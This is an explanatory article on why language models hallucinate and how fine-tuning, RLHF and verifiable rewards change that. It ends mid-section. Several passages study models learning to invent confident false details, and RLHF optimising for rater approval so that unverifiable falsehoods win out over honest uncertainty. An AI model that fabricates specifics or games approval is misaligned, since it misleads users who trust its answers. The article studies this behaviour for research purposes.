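# Training language models not to hallucinate: what feedback and reinforcement learning can do, and why false guesses are hard to separate from useful inference

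## What are hallucinations, and how is a language model trained after pretraining?

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the words so far; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. The writing is equally smooth whether or not the content is true, so errors are hard to spot. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday and doctoral dissertation title of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers. It gave three dates and three different titles, all wrong.

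Developers work on hallucinations mostly during post-training, after the model has learned to write. They show the model example answers, collect human judgements of its output, and reward it when a program confirms that its answer is correct. They can also connect the model to a search engine or compare several of its answers before showing one to the user, but these measures don't change the model itself.

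### What counts as a hallucination

A model's statement can conflict with the prompt, meaning the text the user supplies, or with the world. If a user asks for a summary of a biography that gives a chemist's birth year as 1868, and the model writes 1886, anyone with the biography can catch the error. If the user supplies no biography, a wrong year conflicts only with the world, and someone has to look up the right one.

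Researchers define hallucination differently. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a hallucination test from Meta, call an output that conflicts with the prompt an intrinsic hallucination and one that is inconsistent with the training data an extrinsic hallucination. They distinguish both from factuality, which is correctness about the world. In one of their examples, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the games took place. A model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated, although Paris is right. If a model's training data end in 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest summer games, it is wrong but has not hallucinated, because its answer agrees with its training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) discusses a competing pair of terms, factuality and faithfulness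 (adherence to the supplied context). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the simpler sense of a confident, plausible falsehood, which is usually enough for questions about training.

Wrong answers also differ in how they come about. Suppose someone asks a model when a little-known chemist was born. The model makes a mistake if it gives 1886 because an encyclopaedia in its training text misprinted the year. It guesses if it has only weak grounds for preferring 1868 to the neighbouring years and gives 1868 anyway. A guess can be right, and one labelled as a guess misleads nobody. A confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap in knowledge with invented detail, such as "3 May 1868, in Graz" when nothing in training pointed to that day or that town. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty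 Estimation in Large Language Models* adds that such answers are arbitrary and often contradict each other when someone repeats the question, as with Kalai's three birthdays. To lie, the model would have to have learned the right date and give another in order to mislead, say because its operator had instructed it to hide the chemist's age. Most hallucinations can be explained without any intent to mislead, though whether something inside the network registers a guess as a guess is a separate research question.

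The computer scientist Mary Shaw has objected that the word "hallucination" humanises software and makes plain errors sound like quirks. Even *Why language models hallucinate*, the preprint behind OpenAI's post of the same name, acknowledges that the error differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience. Some researchers prefer "confabulation" or "fabrication", but "hallucination" remains the common term.

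### Pretraining

A language model is a neural network with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn input text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Pretraining sets the parameters by going through an enormous corpus and, at each position, adjusting them slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. As OpenAI points out, the model gets only examples of fluent text, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

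Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. A base model that receives the question about the chemist might continue with more quiz questions, or with a date in the style of a biographical dictionary. The model will assign most of the probability to the right date if the corpus repeated the chemist's birthday many times. If the corpus hardly mentioned it, the model will spread the probability over many dates that would all look normal in that sentence, and the program will draw one of them.

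### Learning from examples and from preferences

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-token method on questions paired with good answers written by people or other models. Asked for the capital of France, the fine-tuned model answers "The capital of France is Paris", where a base model might have produced a list of further questions about capitals. If the example answer for the chemist is "12 June 1868", training makes the model more likely to give that date and to answer in that direct form, whereas if the example is "I don't have a reliable date", training makes that admission more likely. In both cases the training score measures how well the model matches the written example, token by token, and not whether the network had any basis for the date.

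Example answers are expensive, and for many questions people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such choices. A reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, learns to predict which answer people would choose. Lambert gives the standard formula. If the reward model scores answer A at *r*(A) and answer B at *r*(B), then

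P(people prefer A to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%. Only the difference matters, so a score means nothing on its own. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. In the chemist's case, a rater might see "12 June 1868" beside "I don't have a reliable date" and pick one, and the reward model learns whatever features of the text correlate with such choices. It learns to predict approval without checking whether the date is correct.

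In reinforcement learning, the language model receives a question with no example answer and writes its own, which the reward model scores. For each token in the answer, a policy-gradient algorithm calculates the small parameter change that would have made that token more likely. It multiplies that change by a number for how good the answer was, usually the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward. The update makes the answer more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The reward model normally scores only the complete answer, and simpler algorithms apply that score equally to every token, so the chemist's name and the invented birth year are encouraged or discouraged equally. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, adds a second network that estimates a separate value for each token, and it limits the size of each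 update.

The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and hard enough optimisation will find text that scores well without being good. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the model's token probabilities with those it had before reinforcement learning began. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, while a small one lets it change more to increase its reward. The penalty can discourage improvements as well as harmful changes. If the starting model strongly favoured inventing a date for the chemist, the model is also penalised for abandoning that habit. Lambert notes that many developers have switched the penalty off when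 they train models to reason.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, pursues the same goal with a simpler method. For the model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under that model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when two answers to the same question are compared. A developer can therefore skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer against that of the rejected one, with both measured relative to the starting model. If the rater preferred "I don't have a reliable date" to "12 June 1868", DPO makes the first answer more probable relative to the second. The pairs usually come from a fixed collection, so the invented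 dates in them may not be the ones the model would produce now.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

For mathematics, code and short factual questions, a program can compare the model's answer with a known result. This is a verifiable reward, and it needs neither raters nor a reward model. Developers often combine it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. GRPO has the model write several answers to one question and grades each against the rest of its group:

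advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If the model gives four birth dates for the chemist and one matches the reference, that answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right date gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong date about −0.58. The update makes the right date more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The group supplies the baseline, so PPO's second network is unnecessary. But if all four dates are wrong, as will often happen with a truly obscure chemist, every reward equals the average and the group gives no direction for improvement.

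The number and order of stages vary widely. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the classic recipe, used roughly 10,000 example answers, then 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. Several recipes from 2026 train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into a single model.

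### How researchers measure it

A model that lacks the answer to a question can abstain, or decline to answer, for example with "I don't know". Ideally, it would abstain on exactly the questions that fall outside its reliable knowledge. Researchers call the limit of that knowledge the knowledge boundary. Abstaining on questions the model would have answered correctly is called over-abstention, and it makes the model less useful without making it more truthful.

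A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster. On days with a 70% forecast of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. Likewise, about 70% of the birth dates that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence will be right. Calibration is different from accuracy. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are little help in deciding whether to take an umbrella on a particular day.

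Most tests count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but they divide by different totals. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 right out of 100 | 50% |
| Share abstained | 30 abstentions out of 100 | 30% |
| Share wrong, all questions | 20 wrong out of 100 | 20% |
| Share wrong, attempted answers | 20 wrong out of 70 | about 29% |
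| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 20 wrong out of the 50 not answered correctly | 40% |

The measure in the last row comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the firm Artificial Analysis with 6,000 hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. It divides wrong answers by the sum of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions; the example assumes no partly correct answers. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not have the correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, which does not mean that 59% of that model's answers are false. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the share of all questions answered wrongly, which would be 20% in the example.

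Whether a model's hallucination rate looks high or low can depend on the denominator. In the results of Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a comparatively low hallucination rate of 26%, with an accuracy of only 16%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so the model got about 22 of every 100 questions wrong, more than it got right. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model is wrong either. On SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports 24% accuracy for o4-mini and 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The older model got 75% of the questions wrong and the newer one 26%, because the newer one abstained on about half.

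The wording of the instructions and of the answer also affects the results. The AA-Omniscience instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so the test measures guessing by models that have been explicitly invited not to guess. Under its grading rules, an answer that begins "I am not aware of who proposed it, but it could have been" and then offers two possible names counts as an abstention. The same names without the preface would have counted as an attempt.

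### The answer and the process behind it

These methods and measures all apply to what the model writes, but developers want to change how the model arrives at it.

Suppose the training data never gave the chemist's date of birth but did record a doctorate in 1894 at the age of 26. A model that answers "about 1868" has made a useful inference, because it has reached something true that the text did not state. A model that answers "3 May 1868" may have inferred the year in the same way and then invented the day and month. A third model might have no information and guess 1868 by luck. If the checker looks only at the year, all three get full reward. Lambert makes a related point that reward models trained on final outcomes do not capture errors in the reasoning that led to them. Process reward models come closer because they grade each written step, but they are still grading the model's output.

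Penalties have the same problem. Suppose that after training, the model stops giving dates for obscure chemists. It may have become better at separating what it learned from what it is making up. Or training may have caused only pattern suppression, which makes a learned tendency less likely to show in the output, whether or not the tendency is still there. In that case, the model might still invent birthdays for botanists, or it might withhold the sound inference about 1868 along with the invented day in May. All of these models would answer "I don't know" to the training question and receive the same score.

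## Why does a model make things up before it receives any feedback?

A base model invents birth dates before anyone has rated or rewarded its answers, partly because it repeats errors in its training text. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proves that a model trained only on true statements still produces false ones if it is calibrated and some facts follow no pattern. Supervised fine-tuning can then make this worse, because the people who write the example answers don't know which facts the model has learned.

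### Writing compared with judging

The proof compares writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are *E* plausible falsehoods in all, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E* and to reject it otherwise. The model's score on the test then puts a floor under its rate of false statements when it writes:

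error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ.

Here *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training distribution.

The proof starts from the fact that each half of the test counts for half the score, so twice the misclassification rate equals the share of falsehoods accepted plus the share of true statements rejected. The model assigns each accepted falsehood a probability above 1/*E*, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, the model writes one of them at least a tenth of the time. If the rejected true statements make up a tenth of the training distribution, a calibrated model also puts about a tenth of its own probability on statements below the threshold. At most *V* of those statements are valid, each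 with a probability of at most 1/*E*, so valid statements account for at most *V*/*E* of that probability and falsehoods account for the rest.

For example, the chemist's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. If the model has no information about the chemist and gives every date a probability of 1/365, each date falls just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. Doubling that 50% error rate gives 100%. Subtracting 2/364, because the right date and "I don't know" both count as valid, gives a minimum error rate of 99.5% for the model. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

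The lower bound can also be far below the model's actual error rate. Suppose the model has narrowed the birthday down to ten dates, one of them right, and gives each a 10% probability. The classifier then accepts the right date and only nine of the 364 wrong ones, so the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 2%, even though the model gives a wrong date 90% of the time. The bound is therefore much less informative when a model has partial knowledge than when it has nothing to go on.

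The same inequality applies to errors not caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The question contains all the information needed to answer it, but the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

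### Facts that the corpus mentions once

The preprint gives a second theorem for birthdays and similar facts, which needs no classifier. It assumes that these facts are arbitrary, meaning that each person's right answer is drawn at random and independently of everyone else's, so studying other people's birthdays doesn't help. The model's errors then depend on how often it is asked about someone whose birthday never appeared in training.

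Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the missing birthdays, which nobody can count directly. In a sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once, called the singleton rate, approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. Suppose a corpus states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 20%, so the next birthday statement has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. A calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model could remember all 200 birthdays it saw once and still make these errors, because it has no information about the birthdays it never saw.

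In full, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *N* is the number of training examples and the 364 is specific to birthdays. The third term matters more than the "at least 20%" summary suggests. With a million examples it comes to about 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With 100 million examples it shrinks to 1.5 points and the floor rises to about 18%. The preprint also describes a calibrated method that does hardly worse than the singleton rate, so for large corpora the bound is close to the best possible.

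Much of the argument depends on calibration. A model would make no errors if it gave the right date for everyone in its training data and answered "I don't know" about everyone else. But if the corpus nearly always gives a date, this model abstains on 20% of the questions where the training text would have given one. Its δ is about 20%, which cancels the singleton rate and leaves a floor of zero on its error rate. A calibrated base model can't do this, because it answers "I don't know" only about as often as that answer appears in its training text.

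Pretraining tends to produce calibration in this sense. If a model put too much total probability on the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down would lower its training loss, and a flexible network can learn such a simple correction. This is a weak condition, since a model that gave every string the same probability would also meet it. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit the theory, because the base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so.

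The remaining assumptions are that the training data are clean, that there is one way to write each fact, and that users ask about people in proportion to how often they appear in the corpus. None of these holds in practice, and according to the preprint, error rates should be higher as a result. The assumption that facts are arbitrary can also fail, but this helps the model, as with the chemist whose birth year can be inferred from the date of a doctorate.

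In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations where they knew the true distribution of facts. They report that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. They then deliberately made the models overconfident by giving some training facts extra weight. Doing this for 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which reuses their set-up, gives the reduction as up to 40%. The set-up uses bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, so the results help test the theory but are little guide to the size of the effect in a large network.

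### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the singleton result, without prompts or abstentions. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that every computable language model must hallucinate, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. It defines hallucination as any difference between the model's output and the truth, and shows that for any such model there is a possible world where the true answers differ from the model's outputs infinitely many times.

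Suzuki and He (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this result but also prove that, with enough good training data and suitable algorithms, developers can make the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as they like. Both results can hold because the infinitely many inputs on which a model hallucinates can still be a tiny share of what people ask. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) disputes the definition of hallucination. It doesn't count every error as one, and points out that a model could avoid many of the supposedly inevitable wrong answers by saying "I don't know".

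The OpenAI preprint takes the same position under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Its counterexample is a question-and-answer database with a calculator. The system gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would predict ordinary text very badly, so it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense. This seems the most useful way to settle the dispute. Post-training can give up calibration to the corpus, and the practical question is how many correct answers a developer loses to get fewer false ones.

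### How imitation can teach guessing

Supervised fine-tuning is the first opportunity to make that exchange, and it can go wrong. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why in a 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, reported by The Decoder. He pictured the pretrained network as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers from it. Suppose one training example pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph contains that link, the network learns to report what it has stored. Another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". That answer is correct, but if the film is missing from the graph, the network learns to produce a plausible title without any stored fact to support it.

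The opposite mismatch also does harm, because an example that answers "I don't know" to a question about a stored fact teaches the network to withhold such facts. The people who write the examples can't avoid either mistake by being careful, since they don't know which facts the network has stored. Having a stronger model write the examples doesn't help either. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would pick up its ability to follow instructions but would hallucinate more.

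Leo Gao had made a similar argument in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (behaviour cloning means learning by imitation). Someone who knows a fact acts on it confidently. A model that imitates this person without knowing the fact learns to guess and to act on the guess just as confidently. If the model knows more than the person it imitates, it becomes underconfident instead.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument in writing but conceded that the model might simply memorise the new answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. The problem arises when the model generalises from the example. Readers objected in the comments on the post. One noted that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT results, the model trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than the base model. Another argued that training all of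 a network's parameters also updates its stored facts, much as pretraining does. At the time, there was little direct evidence for Schulman's argument.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, already knew. They used short questions derived from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company, and asked each one with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. A fact was "highly known" if the most likely answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, and "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right. The 36% of facts that the model never got right were "unknown".

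The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different mixtures of these categories. They tested it on separate questions, so it had to rely on what it learned in pretraining. The table shows the results for datasets drawn from a single category, first with training stopped at the best point and then after 50 passes through the data.

| Training examples | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts, 50 passes |
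|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The last figure is the striking one. After long training on true but unfamiliar facts, the model failed on almost half of the questions that it had reliably answered before. The damage came late, because the model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. In mixed datasets, unknown examples did almost no harm if training stopped early. As the model went on to learn them, accuracy fell in a nearly straight line. The fitted equation was

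accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of dataset known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned),

which accounted for 86% of the variation. A similar equation held for kinds of question that were absent from fine-tuning. The most certain facts also turned out not to be the best training material. Examples that the model only sometimes got right taught it to use its shakier knowledge better.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". With a dataset that was half known and half unknown, the ordinary model answered every question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. Longer training didn't reduce its accuracy on the questions it answered.

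That study covered one model and short answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the main effect on newer open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. On held-out facts that the model had known well, accuracy peaked at 93% and then dropped about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed steady when the training data contained only facts the model already knew.

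But their explanation differs from Schulman's. They taught the model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million places with realistic names lowered the model's score on real locations by 39 points, while training on a million with random identifiers lowered it by between 0 and 4. Scrambling only part of each name produced a drop in between. If the model were only learning to guess, both kinds of place should have done equal damage, since both were equally unknown to it. They conclude that new facts overwrite old ones stored under similar representations, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan there.

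This is good evidence about why models lose facts they had. It is weaker evidence against Schulman's argument, because Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer that question correctly. Schulman's argument is about questions the model never had the answer to, and a model could have both problems. It could also learn to guess about strange identifiers without starting to guess about Milan.

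Kaplan and colleagues' remedy resembles the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. They first trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy, then penalised the model if its token probabilities drifted from the copy's while it learned the new facts. The loss on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new ones almost as well. On Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and answers, the same method cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

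Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that how new facts are distributed in the training data matters, as well as how many there are. They invented biographies with four attributes per person, trained a model on some of them, and then fine-tuned it on a mixture of known and new facts. When every example of one attribute, such as the subject a person studied, was new to the model, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Even a few new examples did serious harm if all the training facts of that kind were new. The model's attention to the person's name in the question weakened. Training on a small number of known facts at a late stage restored that attention and undid much of the damage.

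### What a model does with an unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested an idea closer to Schulman's claim in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They hypothesized that a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, so it learns the best blind guess for all of them together, then gives that guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

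Researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first version's training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's, they were half B and half C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers drifted towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards B and C.

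When the researchers trained a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar short trivia questions, it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to training questions at random, the model abstained just as often on questions it could have answered as on those it couldn't. So it matters which training questions get that answer, and which questions are unfamiliar depends on the model. Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. With a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions if abstaining also scored −3, and abstained if abstaining scored 0.

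A reward model has the same weakness, because it also has to score claims that it can't check. If its training data include accurate, highly rated biographies of people unfamiliar to it, it learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims, and reinforcement learning then encourages the language model to invent more of them. Kang and colleagues proposed a conservative reward model, which gives low scores when it is uncertain. They trained it on answers written by the same base model. That model's answers on unfamiliar subjects are mostly false and receive low scores, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5. An automatic fact-checker labelled both sets of answers, giving +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one.

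In the biographies that the final models wrote, the average share of true facts was 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone, 53% with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. Much of the gain came from leaving out details. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The conservatively trained model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and much closer to the truth. The conservatively trained model still gave at least as many true facts as the supervised one.

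### Teaching "I don't know" by example

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had already turned the idea into a training method. They asked the model each training question once and compared its answer with the reference. They added "I am sure" to the reference answer if the two matched and "I am unsure" if they didn't, then fine-tuned the model on these extended answers. At test time, the model gives an answer followed by a statement of whether it is sure.

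R-Tuning was scored on how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 100 as a perfect score. On a set of factual questions about subjects left out of training, LLaMA-13B scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller LLaMA-7B did worse with R-Tuning on the same test, scoring 74.6 against 78.1. On each of three sets of unanswerable questions, such as those resting on a false premise, the 13B model declined at least 96% of the time with R-Tuning and at most 12% with ordinary fine-tuning. These last figures look better than they are because they don't measure how often the model declines questions it could answer, so a model that declined everything would score 100%.

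The method also depends heavily on a single test of what the model knows. On a question with four options, a random guess gets the label "I am sure" a quarter of the time. The model might also reach a right answer by inference rather than memory, and the labels don't distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that sorts the questions without reference answers. It asks the model each question ten times and labels the half with the most scattered answers "unsure". This usually worked better, though a model can repeat the same mistake ten times, so agreement between answers doesn't guarantee that they are right.

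These experiments support different explanations of what goes wrong inside the network, but in all of them, whether a training example is good depends on the model being trained. The answer "12 June 1868" is a good example only if the model already knows the chemist's date. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. But sorting examples by whether the model knows the answer takes many queries per fact, and the labels go out of date as training changes what the model knows.

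Reinforcement learning avoids some of this work because it scores answers that the current model produces. An invented date will usually be wrong, so a model that keeps inventing dates should score worse overall. But Goldberg also pointed out that reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it. He suggested first teaching the model a few such answers by example, then using reinforcement learning to train it when to use them.

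## Does human approval make a model more truthful?

RLHF scores each answer by predicting how much people would approve of it. Training on that score has reduced invented content in tasks where raters could easily spot it, but it has often made false answers more convincing where raters couldn't check them.

### What early human feedback achieved

The classic evidence in favour comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors write example answers and rank the model's outputs. On closed-domain tasks such as summarising a text, where the answer shouldn't add anything to what the prompt contains, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT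 gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It was also better at following an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when unsure.

These results don't isolate the effect of approval, because InstructGPT had also learned from the contractors' examples. As a reader of Goldberg's post pointed out, the version trained on examples alone already hallucinated less than GPT-3. Closed-domain tasks are also the easiest for a rater to judge, because the rater has the source text. During training, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, and they asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

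### What labelled errors make possible

A theoretical argument also supports feedback. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether an algorithm could learn to tell if a language model hallucinates. They treat a possible world as the set of statements true in it. The detector has a list of candidate worlds but isn't told which one is real. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. At each step, it also checks whether the model can output certain statements, then outputs a verdict on whether the model ever produces a falsehood. The detector succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, its verdict is right and stays right.

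"Impossible" means that no algorithm can meet this standard for every world on the list, every order of examples and every model. An example in the style of E. Mark Gold's work from the 1960s shows why. Suppose a model can output an endless series of statements, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one candidate world, all of them are true. In another, only the first is true, in another only the first two, and so on.

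An adversary shows the detector statement 1 over and over. If only statement 1 is true, the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually flag the model. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats both until the detector flags the model again, then adds statement 3, and so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, which fits the world where they are all true and the model never errs. But the detector has flagged the model infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right verdict. With true examples alone, the detector can't tell a false statement from a true one it hasn't seen yet.

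Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true examples works only when an algorithm could also use those examples to identify the real world from a list of possible worlds, which can be done for very few lists. If the examples also include errors labelled as false, detection works for every countable list. The detector checks whether the model can output any statement labelled false, and flags the model as soon as it finds one. Because every statement eventually appears with a correct label, this method eventually flags any model that can produce a falsehood and never flags one that can't.

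The negative result is narrow, because it concerns verdicts on a whole model, while users want to know about a particular answer, and it doesn't rule out a detector that is right 99% of the time. The positive result is also idealised, since it sets no limit on how many examples the detector needs and assumes that every label is correct. Karbasi and colleagues present it as theoretical support for RLHF, but a rater who prefers one answer to another hasn't labelled either of them true or false. The researchers leave open what happens when some labels are wrong.

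### How a reward model learns to prefer a false answer

A reward model learns from people's choices by minimising the pairwise preference loss:

loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer)),

averaged over all the pairs. As before, *r* is the reward model's score and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the rejected one and large when it scores lower. Whether either answer is true doesn't enter the formula.

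Suppose a user asks when the chemist was born. Answer A is "3 May 1868, in Graz", which is false. Answer B is "Probably around 1868, but I don't have a reliable date", which is true. The raters can't easily look up the date, and they prefer A in 70 of 100 comparisons because it is more specific. A reward model that gives both answers the same score has an average loss of 0.69. The loss rises to 0.95 if the model scores the true answer 0.85 points higher, and falls to 0.61, the lowest possible value, if it scores the false answer 0.85 points higher. Training therefore moves the reward model towards scoring the false answer higher.

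Reinforcement learning can then turn a majority preference among raters into a near-certain choice by the model. For the model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, the odds of writing A instead of B are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(score gap/β). With a β of 0.1, that factor is (70/30)^10, or about 4,800. Even if the starting model was nine times as likely to write the honest answer, the fully optimised model is more than 500 times as likely to write the false one. Real training usually stops before the model is fully optimised, but it pushes in the same direction, and the 30 raters who preferred the honest answer have almost no influence on the result.

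### What raters miss

The 70% in this example is invented, but there is good evidence that tone affects raters' judgement. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves. The table shows the share of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals.

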